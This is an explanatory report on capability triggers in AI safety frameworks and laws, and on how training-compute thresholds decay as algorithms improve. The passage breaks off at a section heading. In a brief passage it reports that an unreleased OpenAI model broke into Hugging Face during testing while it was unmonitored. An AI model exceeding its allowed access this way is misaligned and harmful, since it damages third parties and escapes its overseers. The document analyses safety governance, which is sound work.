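# Capability triggers in AI safety frameworks, and how to keep them working as algorithms improve

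## What a capability trigger is and what makes it decay

A capability trigger is a rule that requires a specified response when a measured property of an AI model crosses a set threshold. Triggers are the core of most safety frameworks, the published policies in which AI developers state which tests and safeguards each model capability requires. The European Union and California have also written triggers into law. A trigger always takes the form of a conditional, such that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, its developer must take certain precautions before going further. People who disagree about when or whether models will gain a dangerous ability can still agree on what should happen if they do.

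METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework that September, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own frameworks, and four more joined later. METR had counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. Nine of them contained capability lines, most often for help with biological weapons, for cyberattacks and for the automation of AI research. The other three, from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, prescribe safeguards without tying them to such lines.

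### What developers can measure

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication). The largest training runs use more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before.

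Post-training is everything the developer does to the model after pretraining. It includes training the model to follow instructions and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Post-training can make a model much more capable, but the pretraining loss doesn't reflect any of that gain.

Once a model works, developers can test it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and with dangerous-capability evaluations, which each test for one specified harmful ability. When Anthropic examined whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help with biological weapons, for instance, it ran uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model helps a novice. It also tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of biology research skills. The results of such tests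 depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do.

Among these measures, the ones available earlier are less relevant to the danger. A developer knows the planned training compute before a run starts and can watch the loss during the run, but neither number measures a model's weapons or hacking capabilities. An uplift trial measures the danger much more directly, but it requires a working model and human participants.

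### The four parts of a trigger

A capability trigger has a quantity to measure, a threshold, a measurement schedule and a required response. All four were visible when OpenAI tested a forthcoming model called Astra in August 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that a software's makers do not yet know about) for many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI assessed Astra using a mixture of internal evaluation results and expert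 judgement. It ran the tests while Astra was still in development, and within days concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level.

In response, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and put every agentic use of the model under monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment, and a hold on the company's largest planned run of that kind. The trigger was met because OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had these capabilities, even though it had not shown that Astra had them.

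A developer can define a capability threshold in words or in numbers. OpenAI's Critical threshold describes the target capability, the dangerous ability that the trigger is meant to detect, and evaluators must decide which test results amount to it. Microsoft also uses qualitative thresholds, because it considers understanding of these risks too immature for anything more rigid. Anthropic now takes a similar view. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company cannot yet specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

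A trigger's wording can also be ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) explains in its policy's change log that readers could take its threshold for AI-driven acceleration to mean either faster progress in AI capabilities or more productive researchers, so it had to specify the former. The log also records a February 2026 judgement that ruling out that a model had crossed one of the thresholds for automated research had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like".

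Numerical thresholds avoid that problem, but a developer can stay under a threshold such as 50% on some benchmark by testing with weak prompts and few tools, without the model being any safer. METR singles out xAI and Magic, a startup that builds coding models, for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Their frameworks are also the only two of the nine with capability thresholds that METR does not credit with a commitment to full elicitation.

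The measured quantity can even be a forecast. In November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its line for automated AI research because of what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that this model had not met the line. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research and the system card concerns a single model.

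The evaluation schedule determines how much a model's capabilities can improve between tests. Anthropic's first policy set an interval of three months. The company once overran it by three days, and later extended the interval to six months so that its testers would not rush elicitation. Longer intervals require a larger safety margin between the capability level that sets off the trigger and the level considered dangerous. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold margin, which it named a "scaling buffer", but the company later admitted that its evaluations in one area were not designed to establish this buffer and that its methods could not predict it with confidence.

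### Testing, safeguards and halts

Some triggers only require closer scrutiny of a model. The compute thresholds in European and Californian law work roughly this way, since they determine which models' developers must assess and manage severe risks. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added comparable triggers, called Tracked Capability Levels, to its framework. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of that revision, they prompt an assessment and proportionate mitigation before a model reaches one of the company's Critical Capability Levels.

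Other triggers call for safeguards or a halt. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model at the High level, and at the Critical level it also needs them during development. A false alarm from one of these triggers can idle a training run or delay a product, whereas a false alarm from a testing trigger uses evaluators' time and some computing. It therefore makes sense to set testing thresholds low and to require better evidence before a halt. The two kinds of trigger usually operate in sequence, so a model that the testing trigger misses may never undergo the evaluation that would have led to safeguards.

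Frameworks vary in how firmly they bind developers to a response. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight; Amazon's and xAI's have only the deployment conditions. Anthropic has changed its policy since that survey. The earlier version promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally, because if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones may set the pace. It still promises to delay development if needed when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. GovAI thought it better to be honest about such constraints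 than to keep promises that would not survive in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Even a well-placed trigger achieves little if the developer may decide, after it is met, how much of the response to carry out.

The table below lists the main triggers of seven developers and the two laws. The rows for Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon describe their frameworks as METR surveyed them in December 2025, and the Google DeepMind row describes version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for that document. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework.

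| Developer or law | Version | What trips the trigger | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Help with known or novel chemical and biological weapons; capacity for sabotage in high-stakes settings; automated research | Planned safeguards for each line; Risk Reports every three to six months |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: also during development |
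| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Tracked Capability Levels in some areas; Critical Capability Levels above them | Assessment and proportionate mitigation, then stronger mitigation |
| Meta | December 2025 | Help towards listed cyber, chemical and biological threat scenarios | At the critical level, a stop to development if mitigation fails |
| xAI | December 2025 | Quantitative lines for malicious use and loss of control | Safeguards; conditions for halting deployment |
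| Microsoft | December 2025 | Rating from low to critical for weapons, cyber operations and autonomy | Mitigation and deployment decisions that follow the rating |
| Amazon | December 2025 | Critical lines for weapons, cyber operations and automated AI research | Safeguards; conditions for halting deployment |
| EU AI Act | Code of Practice, 2025 | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP; then risk tiers that the developer defines | Risk assessment and mitigation |
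| California SB 53 | 2025 | Training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, for large developers | A published framework with the developer's own capability lines |

Both laws set a threshold for training compute and leave each developer to decide which capabilities count as dangerous in models above it.

### Decay

A trigger measures one thing in order to detect another, and the relation between the two can change. Suppose a trigger watches a quantity q and trips when q reaches the line L. Let d(q, t) be the danger of a typical new model with measurement q at time t. The danger of a model that sits exactly on the line is then

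D(t) = d(L, t).

The trigger keeps its original meaning only if D(t) stays equal to D(0), the level of danger its designers had in mind when they set it. The trigger decays when D(t) drifts away from D(0) while L stays fixed.

Training compute is the simplest example. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute produces, rises as researchers find better methods. If A(t) is the factor by which efficiency has risen since the line was drawn, a model trained with compute C has an effective compute of C × A(t). An example in Anthropic's policy uses a threefold gain per year. At that rate, a model on a line of 10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP after one year and 9 × 10²⁶ after two. If danger increases with effective compute, D(t) rises every year, and models that would once have alarmed the designers fall below the line.

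A trigger defined in words can also become harder to reach as its point of comparison changes. Suppose a model crosses the trigger if it gives novices much more help than they could get elsewhere. Each new release then raises the standard for the next, so a series of small steps could take models well past a dangerous level of capability without any single model appearing to add much. Several developers guard against this by fixing the comparison. In excerpts collected by METR, OpenAI measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Anthropic's trigger for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its comparison.

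A 2026 incident at OpenAI shows what can happen when a model does not set off a safeguard that it should. During testing, an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this model was not being monitored because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI misjudged one model rather than letting a trigger gradually become outdated, but the result was the same, because a safeguard existed and was not switched on.

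D(t) can also fall, and then harmless models set off the trigger. If developers train on material that resembles a benchmark, scores rise faster than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, so a model that just reaches the threshold is less capable than earlier models with the same score. Better defences also lower D(t). For example, the ability to exploit certain software flaws matters less once most users have installed the patches. Needless safeguards cost money, and repeated false alarms make it easier to argue for dropping the trigger.

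A trigger can also fail while D(t) stays the same. Once every new model crosses the line, the required safeguards may still be worth having, but the crossing no longer distinguishes one model from another. OpenAI had already rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High for cybersecurity, so a High rating for Astra would have given no information about the jump in capability from Sol to Astra. Benchmarks can also saturate, which means that models of very different ability all score so close to the maximum that the test cannot tell them apart. D(t) then no longer has a single value.

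The European Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, offers a partial remedy by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's framework shows why such a rule might be needed. If Astra counts as Critical, its successor has no higher cybersecurity tier to reach. However, the rule does not specify where the next tier should go, so a developer could set it so high that a model would become dangerous long before reaching it.

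## Training compute as a trigger

Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York all use training compute as the starting point for their triggers. It is the easiest trigger quantity to count, and the one for which it is easiest to quantify how fast a threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve.

### Counting the operations

In an ordinary ("dense") language model, every weight takes part in processing every token, the word or fragment of a word that the model reads as one unit. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations. A model with N weights that trains on D tokens therefore uses about

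C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts" that send each token through only some of their weights, and for these N is the number of weights a token actually passes through.

A developer chooses N and D before training starts, so it can estimate C in advance. Outsiders can estimate it from the hardware instead. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. A cluster of 50,000 such chips therefore performs 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reaches 10²⁶ operations in about two months.

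The hardware method depends on the observer's guess about number formats. Chips run faster when they handle numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. In a LessWrong reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov says the speed-up is usually twofold, but 4.4-fold for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. An observer who assumes the wrong format will misjudge the total compute by the same factor.

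### The legal lines

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, sets out the practical reasons regulators favoured compute. Training any model requires compute, and the amount can be measured without relying on judgement. Developers can estimate it before training, and inspectors can verify it afterwards. Large training runs also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

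California's SB 53 includes similar criteria. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies to it, how simple it is to tell, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A dangerous-capability evaluation would fail the first criterion, because a developer can't run one until it has a working model.

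President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold, at 10²⁶ operations. It also set a much lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained on DNA or RNA data, according to Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024). President Trump later revoked the order. The EU's AI Act set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold has "high-impact capabilities", which subjects it to the Act's strictest duties for such models, though the developer may try to rebut the presumption. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosures.

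A model can have different compute totals under EU and California law. The EU counts all the compute used to improve a model before release, including compute used to generate synthetic data (training text written by other models). California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

California's law also defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, even one frontier model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. One big training run therefore brings a company under the law, but its smaller models still fall outside the definition of a frontier model, however capable they are.

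Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, warned that cheaper computing and heavy investment could bring more and more models above the law's compute threshold, and presented the annual review as the safeguard against that. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a developer build an equally capable model with fewer operations.

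### How fast a fixed line decays

Suppose algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor g every year. A capability that needed compute C when the line was drawn then needs

C / gᵗ

after t years. At g = 3, a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later. By then it has slipped under the EU's line as well as California's; it passes the EU's after about 25 months.

Much depends on g, and published estimates of it run from about 3 to 60. The low estimates come from studies of prediction error. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation relating a model's error to its size, training data and date, then calculated how much less compute later models needed to reach the same error. The compute needed halved about every eight months, which makes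 g about 2.8, though the data were consistent with anything from five to fourteen months. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a doubling of efficiency every nine months for both language models and image classifiers, which makes g about 2.5. The threefold gain in Anthropic's policy is in the same range.

The estimate of 60 comes from a LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. The post sorts models into bands by their scores on a capability index and tracks how the least compute needed to reach each band changed over time. The result is fragile. In one band, the compute requirement fell by 3.5 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3,000, even after excluding xAI's Grok 3, an influential data point. The analyst denied that one or two models drove the overall figure. But in the discussion under the post, the analyst cited as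 the main evidence of the method's unreliability the wide spread of results and their sensitivity to choices that should hardly matter.

| Yearly gain g | Basis | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold | What 10²⁶ FLOP becomes after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Doubling every nine months | 30 months | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | Anthropic's example | 25 months | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 | Illustration | 12 months | 10²³ |
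| 60 | *Catch up algorithmic progress* | 7 months | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

The estimates of 3 and 60 differ partly because the studies hold different things constant. Prediction error reflects only pretraining, whereas scores on a capability index also rise with reinforcement learning and better data. The higher figure also describes developers catching up to a level that another developer has already reached. They can copy published methods and train on text from the stronger model that got there first, and their compute totals do not include the compute used to build that model.

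Algorithmic gains also depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) switched off individual innovations in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain, whereas earlier work had inferred a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023. Much of the difference came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute. The same g therefore does not apply to both a laboratory's largest run and a start-up's modest one.

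Some gains that people call algorithmic don't affect whether a training run crosses a compute threshold. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, from another online debate, disputes that better engineering of training systems brought gains of up to 20-fold. Its evidence is that the share of peak speed that large runs achieve varied by less than a factor of two over six years. Whichever figure is right, most of this engineering makes the same operations faster or cheaper without changing their number.

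The compute needed for a given capability cannot keep falling 60-fold a year for long. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP in three years, several hundred times less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The figure better describes how quickly followers reduce the compute needed for a capability once somebody has shown that it is possible. The lower estimates are more relevant to a law meant to catch the first dangerous model, but even at those rates a fixed compute threshold is badly out of date within about two years.

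### What the count leaves out

Better pretraining algorithms are only one of the problems with using training compute as a trigger. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, and more pretraining compute fairly reliably meant a more capable model. In a 2025 article with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, described how that relationship had weakened.

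The main example is OpenAI's o1, which was probably GPT-4o with additional "reasoning training", a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length before answering. At its highest setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, so the two models' total training operations would differ by less than 10%. Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as the pretraining of its base model.

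According to Epoch AI, developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training about tenfold every three to five months at the time, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. As reasoning training takes up more of the total, total training compute becomes a less reliable indicator of what the model can do.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the detailed outputs of a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training compute. Meta later trained two of its Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one called Behemoth. SB 53's definition covers the student's own training and later changes to it, but does not mention the training of the teacher. A company that owns both models is still covered if the teacher is above the compute threshold, but a start-up that distils a rival's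 model may not be, because the rival used the compute that produced the capability.

Other compute is just as easy to miss. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with a stronger model, GPT-4o, took about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining budget. Other models built practice environments for Kimi K2, a Chinese model, including the tasks and marking schemes. Reinforcement learning can also depend on a separate reward model that grades the answers, and the laws do not specify whether the compute used to train it counts.

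Measures of training compute cannot include capability gains after release. Users can give a model more time to think, a web search tool or a place to run code, and OpenAI's o3 does significantly better with tools than without. The software in Anthropic's Claude Code makes an existing model far better at programming without further training.

Epoch AI notes that regulators could update their compute thresholds from time to time if only pretraining algorithms were changing. The rules in the next section would make such updates automatically. Epoch AI doubts that updates are enough when the whole training process is changing, because nobody yet understands how much each kind of compute adds to capability or how the kinds interact.

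### The disclosure of December 2026

Developers usually keep their training totals secret, so for a long time outsiders could not tell how much less reliably a legal compute threshold identified the most capable models. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier of capability, and that many had used considerably less.

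IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises the rest of the post. McCandlish thought outsiders generally overestimate what Anthropic spends on training, and that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, not only more compute. As AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow. McCandlish admitted that Anthropic would lose some competitive advantage by publishing the figure, but considered the question too important to policy to keep the figure private.

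Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a related prediction the same day. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) deals mainly with pretraining loss. But according to 机器之心, Kaplan also wrote that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even with no limit on the speed of its internal research. Such a developer would never train a frontier model as SB 53 defines it, so the law would not apply to it.

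An earlier sign of this came in March 2025, when Willison (2025) published a statement from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, but according to McCandlish, most of those released in 2026 were still below the threshold.

The disclosure doesn't include a total for any model or identify which ones were above 10²⁶. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training. It is still unclear which number format Anthropic counted in, and whether the totals include the compute used to generate synthetic data or train a teacher model. If a model below 10²⁶ learned from one above it, the disclosure would be weaker evidence about the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and stronger evidence of the limits of counting compute one training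 run at a time.

Nesov thought McCandlish's wording was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and guessed that several Opus models had used less. One of these, Opus 4.8, might owe some of its ability to distillation from Mythos 5. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an outside analysis, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos 5, thirteen times the American threshold. If that is about right, SB 53 still covers Anthropic as a developer, and the gap concerns its smaller but highly capable models.

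The figure also matters for proposed treaties that would slow AI development by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, under which developers could safely publish their algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers assumed, more clusters are big enough to train them, and secret projects become easier. Nesov replied that this depends on where the most dangerous capabilities begin. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the training methods of 2026 are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and a secret project would have to hide a lot of hardware.

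### The dispute over 10²⁵

According to McCandlish, Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026, it has proposed 10²⁵ for models from large developers. McCandlish argues that 10²⁶ alone can miss capable models. The lower threshold might well affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, and McCandlish considered that reasonable. Also in June 2026, Anthropic called for governments to have the power to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*).

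McCandlish also blamed reliance on the compute line for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, but moving the line might not have changed the outcome. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported the state's position that the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, which is a separate test from the definition of a frontier model.

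In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill, which treats models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected at once. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that, as written, it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

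Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports the argument that large laboratories can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so the rule could protect the companies it is meant to restrain. According to the article, the proposed threshold is about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ FLOP used to train leading models.

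That comparison does not fit what McCandlish disclosed four days later. Any Claude model trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP used less than ten times a 10²⁵ threshold, and some of those models advanced the frontier. The concern about small companies is better founded. At the speeds given above, 10²⁵ FLOP takes an H100 about 7 million hours, which would cost $14 million at $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up can afford that, and more will be able to as chips get cheaper.

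A company-size test would meet most of this objection. SB 53 already uses a $500 million revenue threshold to identify large developers, and a federal law could apply a lower compute threshold only to companies with revenue above a similar level. However, a start-up with little revenue and a dangerous model would escape the stricter duties. California may be moving towards broader coverage. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training and deployment.

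Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would also be a temporary fix. At g = 3, it would offset about two years of progress.

### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the best-known case for using compute as a trigger in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They propose using training compute to select models for closer scrutiny, then using evaluations and risk assessments to decide which safeguards those models need. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not determine safeguards, but they consider it the best available measure for the initial selection because it correlates with capability, it is known early, and outsiders can verify it.

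Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence from the same period, adds that without some filter, regulators would have to demand expensive dangerous-capability tests of every new model, including thousands that obviously pose no such risk, and start-ups would suffer most. Other filters, such as the number of users, track capability less well and are often known only after release.

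In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker called the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. Hooker argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that smaller models often outperform much larger ones. Researchers also cannot predict which abilities will appear at which scale, so they have no good grounds for choosing one threshold over another. If regulators do use compute, Hooker recommended that they adjust the threshold over time and combine it with other measures of risk.

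Hyperdimensional contrasts the incentives of banks and AI developers. Banks generally want to grow, so a rule that applies above a certain size works against their ambitions, whereas AI developers already want to use less compute because it costs them money. About a year after the original GPT-4, for example, Cohere released a model that outperformed it with roughly one eighteenth as many weights. The essay concludes that regulators have two bad options: raise the threshold along with the frontier, in which case smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities below it, or leave it fixed, in which case growing computing power eventually brings much of the industry under the rules.

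Both defenders and critics of compute thresholds cite the unpredictability of large models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until the ability appeared quite suddenly at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Defenders see such surprises as a reason to examine every unusually large model, while Hooker thinks they show that nobody can say where the threshold belongs. The two positions are closer than they sound, since neither treats a compute total as a measurement of danger, and Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the threshold and add other metrics to it.

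In practice, they disagree about how many dangerous models a compute filter misses. In 2024 the defenders could reasonably expect few misses, and Transformer pointed out that frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. McCandlish's disclosure undercuts that expectation for a threshold of 10²⁶. At least for Anthropic's models, a first filter at that level no longer serves the purpose Heim and Koessler gave it. A filter at 10²⁵ probably still catches most of the models that matter.

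Regulators could also count a company's compute instead of a model's. Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations as one way to avoid disputes over which operations belong to which model. 机器之心 reports Kaplan as saying that compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research, with large amounts going into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which lends the idea some support. A company total would include both the teacher and the student, but also the compute that serves ordinary customers, unless the law excluded it. An inspector also could not use the total to decide which of the company's models to test first.

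## Indexing a compute line to algorithmic progress

A fixed compute line becomes a less accurate indicator of capability as algorithms improve, so somebody has to move it. Indexing means moving the line by a rule set in advance, without a new decision each time. Researchers and companies have proposed or tried several such rules, while lawmakers in Europe and California have left revision to officials.

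### Dividing the line by the efficiency gain

The most direct rule divides the line by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the line was set. Suppose a law sets a line of 10²⁶ FLOP when the best training method needs that much compute to reach a certain loss. Later, a developer reaches the same loss with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, so the line drops to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

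A regulator could instead leave the line at 10²⁶ FLOP and count effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain. This always gives the same answer as lowering the line. For example, a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the new method has an effective compute of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and crosses the line.

Gundlach and colleagues define the gain f(C) so that the new method with compute C / f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. They measured it in small models by recording how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older design, but the combined changes improved on it only 7.9-fold. A regulator who multiplied the published gains would therefore cut a compute line of 10²⁶ to 4.6 × 10²⁴ instead of the correct 1.3 × 10²⁵.

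Gains that grow with scale, like the transformer's, add another error. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls in proportion to C^−0.10 under the old method and C^−0.11 under the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.10/0.11) ≈ C^0.09.

A gain of 4 in experiments at 10²⁰ FLOP then becomes a gain of 14 at 10²⁶, and the line should be at about 7 × 10²⁴ instead of 2.5 × 10²⁵. Checking this directly would require training a model with the outdated method at 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $140 million at the chip prices used in the previous section.

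Measured algorithmic progress also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts models that share one design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, simply because the models get bigger, but stays at twice that of an ordinary dense model. No new algorithm is introduced after the first model, and the compute needed for a given performance does not change, so the line should stay where it is. An index based on the LSTM comparison would lower it by 39% a year.

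Efficiency estimates also lag behind algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still takes its pretraining estimate from Ho and colleagues, whose data end in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues' data also end in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. They cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If that is right, an index based only on pretraining studies would now leave the compute line ten times too high.

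A regulator could avoid the wait by setting in advance how fast the compute line falls and correcting the rate later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts efficiency gains at roughly two- to sixfold a year. Suppose a law divides its line by three every year and the true gain is sixfold. After three years, a model trained with compute equal to the line has eight times the effective compute that lawmakers intended. If the true gain is twofold, the line is 3.4 times stricter than they intended. An annual correction would keep the error within a factor of two, but it would require data on the true gain.

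Developers hold most of those data, and they differ in how efficiently they use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers' own techniques change the compute needed for a given capability by up to 61-fold, whereas improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5-fold over the period studied. An industry-wide index would therefore be too lenient on the most efficient developers and too strict on the least efficient. An index for each developer would be more accurate, but a company could keep its compute line high by understating its progress.

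Heim and Koessler also pointed out that effective compute is always relative to some measure of performance, and that researchers haven't agreed on which measure to use or when in a model's life to take it. Loss changes smoothly with compute but is only distantly related to real harm. Benchmarks are more closely related to harm, but developers can game them. Verifying a company's effective compute would require access to trade secrets, and publishing it could reveal the company's algorithmic progress to competitors. Heim and Koessler thought a standard basket of benchmarks might one day make effective compute the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, but they advised regulators against using it for now and considered it best suited to use within companies.

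### The fourfold and sixfold testing triggers

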